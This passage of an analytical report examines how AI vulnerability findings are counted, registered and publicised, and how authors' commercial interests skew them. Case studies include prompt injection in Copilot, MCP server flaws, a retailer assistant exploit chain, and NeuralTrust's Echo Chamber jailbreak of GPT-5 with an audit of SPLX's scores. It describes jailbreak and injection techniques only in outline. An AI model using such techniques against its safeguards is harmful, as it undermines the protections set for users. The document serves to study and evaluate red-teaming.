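CVE totals depend just as much on definitions. Fluency Security counted only four CVEs in AI frameworks and their implementations in 2024, excluding secondary tools. All four involved prompt injection. Anyone quoting a total should say whether it includes every bug in a product that uses AI or only attacks that depend on a model's behaviour.

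### Other registries

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts AI failures by the stage of development where they arise, so it can include problems that CVE leaves out. Keller mentions it as a constructive effort but not as a universal registry. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes another database that would record a standard set of facts about each flaw's model, data and deployment. It also proposes severity scores that can change over time, which would suit models better than fixed scores.

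Incident registries collect different information. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes one meant to stop AI agents from repeating earlier failures. The OECD's monitor describes AI incidents and hazards by their effects on people. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) covers CoSnitch and explains the threat to users' privacy and property. It also names the two affected products, Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot, and dates Microsoft's patch to August 2026, so both administrators and policymakers could use it.

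None of these is as widely used as CVE, whose identifiers already appear in scanners, contracts and government orders. The best arrangement would be to keep agent exploits and data leaks on the CVE list, where people who rely on those sources can find them, and give model weaknesses their own identifiers. A finding that involved both could have two linked records.

### What a model-weakness record would need

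An identifier for a jailbreak has to describe a measurement, because the model may resist the attack on most attempts and change without notice. A record could look like this invented example:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, version dated 3 November 2026, through the programming interface with standard safeguards |
| Technique | A general description, with the prompts held privately |
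| Test set | 100 requests about cyberattacks, from a named and dated collection |
| Success rate | 31 of 100 requests within ten attempts each (95% interval 23% to 41%), under a stated rule for success |
| Test date | 10 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 8 February 2027, or earlier if the developer announces a change to the model or its safeguards |

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* includes some of this information. It lists the model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the versions of the assistant, the code editor and the operating system. Its synopsis states that the attack did not work on every attempt but gives no success rate. Without that rate, someone who repeats the test after an update can't tell whether the update helped.

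Suppose the developer of Model X improves its safeguards and the same attack then succeeds on two of 100 requests, with a confidence interval of about 0.6% to 7%. The record should include this result and its date alongside the original 31% success rate. Marking the weakness "fixed" would be wrong because the attack still works sometimes, and listing only the original rate would be unfair to the developer.

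The expiry date applies only to the measurement, so the weakness may remain after that date. The date needs to be fixed because developers may not announce every change. If nobody has repeated the test by then, the record's status should become "unknown", which CVE records already use for products that may or may not be affected.

The registry would also need a rule for duplicates. It could give two techniques the same identifier if a defence against one also blocks the other. Only testing can establish that, and usually only the developer can test a new defence before release. An independent registry would therefore need access to the models as well as a place to publish. A reporting tool such as FLARE-AI could collect the original findings, but most of the records would eventually expire unless somebody paid for retests.

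## Reading a report whose author has something to gain

Nearly everyone who publishes or disputes an AI vulnerability gains if readers believe them. That is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it, since a company can profit from a true finding. An author's interests suggest which way they are likely to err, and so which parts of a report to check first.

No study appears to have measured how far these interests distort reports on AI flaws, although there are individual cases and accounts from people who handle reports. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many failed tests go unreported, how much finders inflate severity, or whether tests paid for by vendors produce different results from other tests. Bounty platforms could measure severity inflation by comparing the rating a finder proposed with the company's final rating. They would also need an independent rating to tell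 which side was wrong, because companies have their own reasons to mark a finding down.

### What each party gains

| Party | What benefits it | Distortion to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Readers worried enough to buy a defence | Alarming headlines, broad conclusions from one attack, a remedy the company happens to sell |
| Bounty hunter | Many accepted reports with high ratings | Inflated severity, one flaw split into several, weak reports sent in bulk |
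| Developer | Low ratings and a reputation for safety | Narrow definitions of a jailbreak, favourable choice of tests, silence |
| Rival or business partner | A competitor's trouble or a partner's success | Selective warnings and endorsements |
| News outlet | Attention | A famous company in the headline, whoever made the faulty software |

Security companies often publish a finding and an advertisement on the same page. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, under a name that recalls Log4Shell. AIR claims in the title that millions of agents are affected. Around the article, it announces its own launch, offers product demonstrations and links to a shop selling branded caps. The marketing doesn't make the flaw less real, but a count of "affected" agents normally includes every agent an attacker could reach, and a start-up introducing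 itself has little reason to emphasise the much smaller number that have been attacked.

Company research can also reach readers as news. Millstone wrote *A flaw in three major AI agent platforms* on behalf of the data company Redpanda, but the article also appeared on the website of the Conway Daily Sun, a local American newspaper. According to the full headline, the flaw shows "why guardrails don't work". The flaw is evidence about those three products, but a conclusion about guardrails in general would need many more tests.

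A company can gain from reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. Expel's post gives a low estimate of how many AI flaws attackers exploit, and it also faults vulnerability scanners for missing some of the important ones. Expel sells monitoring, so a reader who concludes that most flaws are harmless, but that scanners can't pick out the rest, is a likely customer.

Bounty hunters have a simpler incentive to overstate severity. A hunter who rates a Medium flaw as Critical may be paid more if the reviewer agrees, and usually risks nothing worse than a correction.

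Developers grade reports about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages them to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. In the experience of Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, developers listen, but they dispute severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act. This testimony comes from people with their own interest in the matter, since FAR.AI tests models and an independent grading body would need organisations like it. Developers also have some reason not to grade too low, because a finder who feels cheated may publish the vulnerability, and an attack after a "minor" rating would be very embarrassing.

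Partners are the hardest to predict. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to the government, and it also sells its own AI models. It could have had selfish reasons either to exaggerate the finding or to bury it, so we can infer very little from its interests about whether the finding was right.

### Published successes and unpublished failures

Suppose 20 teams attack the same product. Nineteen fail and move on, and the one that succeeds publishes. The teams' actual success rate is 5%, but readers see only the one successful test, a rate of 100%, even though everything in the report is true.

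When teams publish only their successes, a published success is much weaker evidence about a product than it seems. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of breaking a strong product and a 50% chance of breaking a weak one. If 20 teams try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% for the strong product (1 − 0.95²⁰) and almost 100% for the weak one. A reader who initially thought the product was equally likely to be strong or weak should put the chance that it is weak at about 61% after seeing one published success. That chance would be 91% if a single team had promised in advance to publish whatever it found and then reported a success.

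Famous products also attract more testers, which can make them look less secure than equally strong products. If each team independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 64% for a product attacked by 20 teams and about 10% for one attacked by two.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days. All four flaws may need urgent repair, because a flaw is dangerous no matter how many other teams missed it. But nobody knows how many teams tried, so the four successes can't show how hard the agents were to break.

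Developers can select results too, by running many tests and publicising the ones their models pass. Medical researchers register trials before starting them, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Security companies and developers could likewise post a dated plan before testing that names the products, the attacks and what counts as success, and then publish every result.

### Alt Security and the Anthropic headline

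Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Six days later, Newsweek published *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), about dozens of flaws that the security company Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other programs. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and donated it to a foundation in December 2025.

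The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's systems. Noa Hen, co-founder of Alt Security, told Newsweek that the flaws mainly came from how other developers had implemented MCP. She said she did not blame any one company, and praised Anthropic for giving the protocol to an independent body. All of this is in the article, so a careful reader would get a very different impression from someone who saw only the headline.

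The claims in the article have unequal support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A flaw in Amazon's MCP server let researchers bypass some authentication checks in a test account | Amazon confirmed it in a bulletin on 27 October and thanked the researcher |
| Three flaws in a tool for software repositories could expose code and login details | Alt Security's account, which adds that the exposure depends on how a customer deploys the tool |
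| A flaw in the Ruflo platform could expose private networks | Alt Security's account, for certain configurations only |
| Many of the dozens of other flaws still await repair | Alt Security's word |
| Businesses are adopting AI faster than they can secure it | An opinion that the flaws are consistent with but don't establish |

Alt Security said that fixes existed for the five flaws it had made public, which is decent evidence that those flaws were real. It was right to keep the unrepaired ones private, though outsiders can't yet tell how many are serious or how many a vendor would confirm.

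The timing is somewhat suspicious. Alt Security shared its findings with Newsweek four weeks after Amazon's bulletin but within days of the flotation, when a story about Anthropic would draw far more readers than one about MCP servers. The article also describes Alt Security's AI testing tool, Peter. However, there is no evidence that Alt Security chose the date for publicity or influenced the headline. A more accurate headline would have named Amazon, whose software contained the only flaw publicly confirmed by its maker.

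### Rein Security's unnamed retailer

Outsiders could look up Amazon's bulletin, but they cannot check the finding in SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Rein Security said it had found a chain of flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant on 12 March 2026 and reported them the next day. When it published on 16 July, 125 days after the report, it said the retailer had still not fixed them. It withheld the retailer's name "for legal reasons".

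Rein waited more than twice as long as Transluce's 60-day rule would require. Keeping the retailer anonymous protects shoppers while the flaws are unfixed, but it also means only Rein and the retailer know whether the account is accurate. The article includes no comment from the retailer and no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the attack works every time or worked only once.

Rein ran the project to show that gateways, which filter the traffic to and from a language model, do not provide enough protection. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, the company sells competing software that runs beside an agent and analyses its prompts, its calls to other programs and its use of databases. Rein announced the $25 million investment twelve weeks after publishing the retailer finding.

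If the account is accurate, the attack shows that filtering a model's messages isn't always enough, but it isn't evidence that Rein's product would have done better. Someone would have to repeat all five stages with the product installed to establish that. They would also have to check that it lets ordinary shoppers through, since a product that blocks everything would stop the attack too. An independent coordinator such as CERT/CC could confirm, without naming the retailer, that it had seen the evidence and contacted the company.

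### When a developer doesn't answer

When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025, the developer may have had a stronger interest than he did. The published account is his own, and it establishes that he received only an automated reply, but not why.

He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain this kind of silence. They quote a 2024 warning by legal scholars that fear of liability can deter developers from documenting their models' risks, because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. OpenAI's testimony is good evidence that liability matters to at least one developer, but it is little help in determining what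 happened to an email at another company.

The legal incentive to ignore a report is also less clear than it first appears. A developer that ignores a report still leaves a record, because the finder keeps copies of the report and the automated reply. That record may be worse for the developer, since it shows that the developer received a warning and did nothing.

A company may also fail to answer a report because it lost track of it. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* describes how the security company Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the rail operator's chatbot on 11 June 2025 and received no reply. On 7 July the researchers reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn. They later learned that Eurostar had apparently outsourced its reporting process just as their message arrived, and had no record of the message. At one point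 Eurostar accused them of blackmail, although it had publicly invited people to report flaws. It has since fixed the chatbot.

An outsider cannot tell whether the email was lost, the team was overworked, someone deliberately ignored the report, or someone quietly fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper could have narrowed the possibilities by repeating his test at intervals. If the jailbreak had stopped working within days of his message, that would probably have meant somebody had read it, though an unrelated update could also have stopped the jailbreak.

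### The flood of weak reports

Companies that receive reports have reason to be sceptical, because many reports are bad. On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on finding vulnerabilities with AI, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before. Many were duplicates, including reports of flaws that a company's own staff had found months earlier. Others contained fabricated evidence, or cited files and functions that did not exist. Some described real bugs that did not affect security.

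Good presentation is no longer a sign of quality. Participants said that obviously worthless submissions were becoming rarer, but that long, professional-looking reports could still be wrong and took longer to reject. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, especially when the finder asks a model for a score. Models may do better if they assess each CVSS metric against its definition.

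The forum did not measure how common fabricated reports are. Its participants chose to attend, and the organisers described their polls as a trial run for a broader survey. A minority of participants thought that reports had recently improved, especially in their demonstrations. Researchers were generally more positive about automation than open-source maintainers. This is unsurprising, since automation saves researchers work and creates more for maintainers.

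Bounties can make it profitable to send reports without checking them. Suppose an AI tool can produce a plausible report for $2, and one report in 100 earns $500. Someone who sends 100 reports spends $200 and makes a profit of $300, so they have no reason to check the reports first. If each report takes the maintainers an hour to check, they spend 100 hours to find one flaw.

A huge number of other products rely on curl, a free program for transferring data. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying for vulnerability reports at the end of the month, so that people would have less reason to send badly researched ones. The project continued to accept reports without payment. Ending the reward addresses the arithmetic above, but it also takes money away from careful finders.

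Projects can instead make bad reports harder to submit. Speakers at the forum wanted finders to supply a short description, a working demonstration, a test and, where possible, a proposed fix. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool under development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist before a maintainer has to read it. This check would catch crude fabrications but not false claims about real code.

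### What commercial research contributes

Commercial findings often hold up. The company Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed, and later tests supported Cisco's main conclusion about DeepSeek R1. Commercial researchers may well also press vendors for longer than an academic trying to finish a paper would. Eurostar repaired its chatbot after Pen Test Partners had pursued the company for weeks, and Cursor named a safe version only after Mindgard had published its findings.

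Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises a well-conducted case. In less than 72 hours, researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to find a route from the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, through a weakness in OpenAI's login system, to employees' accounts and an internal code repository. The research was authorised, and the team proved its access by proposing one harmless change to the code, then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report and paid $6,500. Because the company that had been broken into confirmed the problem, most doubts about the finders' motives are settled.

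A bounty of that size pays for a few days of skilled work if the work succeeds. But suppose a company needs 20 projects to get one good finding, and each costs $5,000. Each success then costs $100,000, of which the bounty covers 6.5%. The rest has to come from customers and investors, whom the company attracts partly by publicising its successes. The company keeps the 19 failures out of sight for the same reason, but the money from customers and investors also pays for those projects, and few other funders have offered to.

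Readers can accept that a report's author has something to gain and ask for better evidence. An advertisement at the end of a report does them no harm if the methods are described well enough for a sceptic to check.

### GPT-5's first day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reports that two AI security companies jailbroke the model in a day. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reports that it "fell in 24 hours" to NeuralTrust, after xAI's Grok-4 had lasted two days.

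NeuralTrust got past the new model's safeguards within a day by combining storytelling with Echo Chamber, a technique from June in which a series of harmless-looking messages gradually leads a model towards a forbidden answer. The result shows that an existing method still worked on a new model, which is a fair criticism of OpenAI because it could have tested for it. But the 24 hours understate the difficulty of the attack, since they exclude the time NeuralTrust had already spent on the technique.

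OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models, had made the opposite claim. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes Microsoft's view that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. OpenAI said that over 400 outside testers and experts had spent more than 9,000 hours on the work, and told CyberScoop that it had used StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark. The number of hours doesn't measure the results of the testing. A model can improve on standard tests while remaining easy to break in a long conversation, so NeuralTrust's success doesn't contradict Microsoft's comparison with earlier models.

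SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, called GPT-5's performance "terrible" and suggested that the two developers had "probably" run tests with little relevance to industry. He was guessing about unpublished work. SPLX published its own figures in *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), dated the day after the model's release.

The figures changed as other people repeated them. SPLX gave GPT-5 without a system prompt an overall score of 11 and a security score of 2.26. CyberScoop reported the security score as 2.4%. A United Nations University blog post stated that the model had failed 89% of security tests. That number isn't in SPLX's report, but it is 100 minus the overall score of 11. The subtraction treats the score as a percentage of tests passed, which SPLX never said it was. The overall score also covers more than security, including whether a chatbot promotes competitors.

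### An audit of SPLX's report

SPLX tested GPT-5 with no system prompt, with a basic safety prompt, and with a prompt strengthened by SPLX's own product. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against each configuration and ran the same tests on an older model, GPT-4o.

| Configuration | GPT-5 security | GPT-5 safety | GPT-5 business alignment | GPT-5 overall | GPT-4o overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
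| No system prompt | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 | 11 | 29 |
| Basic prompt | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 | 57 | 81 |
| SPLX's hardened prompt | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 | 55 | 97 |

A fourth category, for hallucination and trustworthiness, has a score of 100 for GPT-5 with either prompt and no score without one. Checking the report against the questions a usable finding has to answer gives this result:

| Question | What SPLX published | What a reader can conclude |
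|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Pictures of one disguised request and GPT-5's answer | One attack apparently worked |
| Rate | Scores, with no attempts per scenario, settings, judge or formula | The scores aren't attack success rates |
| Comparison | GPT-4o on the same tests, but no test of what attackers could do with other tools | GPT-5 did worse on SPLX's measure, and the capability gain is unknown |
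| Severity | No rating of individual findings | "Nearly unusable" for enterprises is SPLX's opinion |
| Disclosure | No mention of telling OpenAI before publication | Unknown |
| Interest | An offer of a free scan, and advertisements for the hardening it tested | SPLX gains if readers distrust the default model |

The headline result, for GPT-5 with no system prompt, is the least informative. SPLX's business alignment category measures whether a model refuses tasks outside its domain, avoids promoting competitors and keeps information from leaking. A model with no system prompt hasn't been assigned a domain or told whose competitors to avoid promoting, so it has little chance of scoring well. GPT-4o scored 0.00 in the same configuration. A company building a customer service assistant would normally write a system prompt, so the second row of scores is more relevant to it.

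It is unclear what the basic prompt was. SPLX calls it minimal and generic when describing the method, but elsewhere attributes it to OpenAI and refers to "OpenAI's internal prompt layer". UNU took this to mean the standard protection in ChatGPT. If the prompt was SPLX's own, the results for that configuration don't describe any product OpenAI sells.

The report's most interesting result is the gap between GPT-5's score of 57 and GPT-4o's 81, because both models faced the same tests with the same kind of prompt. The gap is too large to be chance if each of the 1,000 scenarios counted as a pass or a fail. GPT-5 may have been easier to attack, but OpenAI had also trained it to give "safe completions", which help as far as safety rules allow, where earlier models would have refused. A judge that counts anything except a refusal as a failure would mark many of these answers as unsafe. SPLX describes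 the new training in its introduction but doesn't explain how its judge treated such answers, so readers can't tell how much each explanation accounts for the gap.

SPLX also notes that GPT-5 switches between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, but doesn't report which one answered. The two might resist attacks differently.

The results for SPLX's own product are stranger. SPLX states that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". In its table, hardening improved the scores for security and business alignment but lowered the safety score from 57.15 to 51.57 and the overall score from 57 to 55. A plain average of the four categories would have risen from about 61 to 69. If SPLX used a weighted average with the same weights before and after hardening, safety must have counted for at least about 70% of the total to produce the published numbers. SPLX may have had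 a good reason to weight safety so heavily, such as more scenarios in that category, but it gives none.

A drop of two points could be chance, so the table doesn't show that hardening made GPT-5 worse, but it doesn't support the sales claim either. The product did much better on GPT-4o, where the overall score rose from 81 to 97. GPT-4o's security score fell from 81.95 with no prompt to 52.37 with the basic safety prompt. This might be because safety instructions make a model easier to attack in some tests, or because the scoring is unstable.

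SPLX deserves credit for publishing numbers that undermine its own pitch and for including an older model as a comparison. But it still had a strong commercial interest. SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025) reports that the cloud security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November, less than three months after SPLX's report. Nothing connects the sale to the report, but a start-up benefits when articles about a famous launch mention it.

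An accurate summary of the evidence would be much less dramatic than the headlines:

In SPLX's own tests, GPT-5 with a basic safety prompt scored 57 overall and GPT-4o scored 81. SPLX's hardened prompt raised GPT-4o's overall score but not GPT-5's. SPLX did not publish its judge or scoring formula.

SPLX could most easily raise confidence in the comparison by publishing the scoring formula, the exact basic prompt, the number of attempts per scenario and the model settings. It could then have people who don't know which model wrote each answer grade a random sample, including partly helpful answers. If GPT-5 still did much worse than GPT-4o, the new style of answering would no longer plausibly explain the gap. To check the claim about hardening, a tester with no stake in the product should choose new attacks and measure how many ordinary requests each prompt causes the model to refuse.

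Someone outside SPLX would also need to repeat the tests and publish the outcome either way. Readers seldom learn whether anyone has done this. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, includes a line on verification in its database of published attacks. In one entry, it calls the attack "paper-reported" and says that independent reproduction "is not documented". With a similar line at the top of SPLX's report, readers would have known on the first day that the scores came from one company's unrepeated test.
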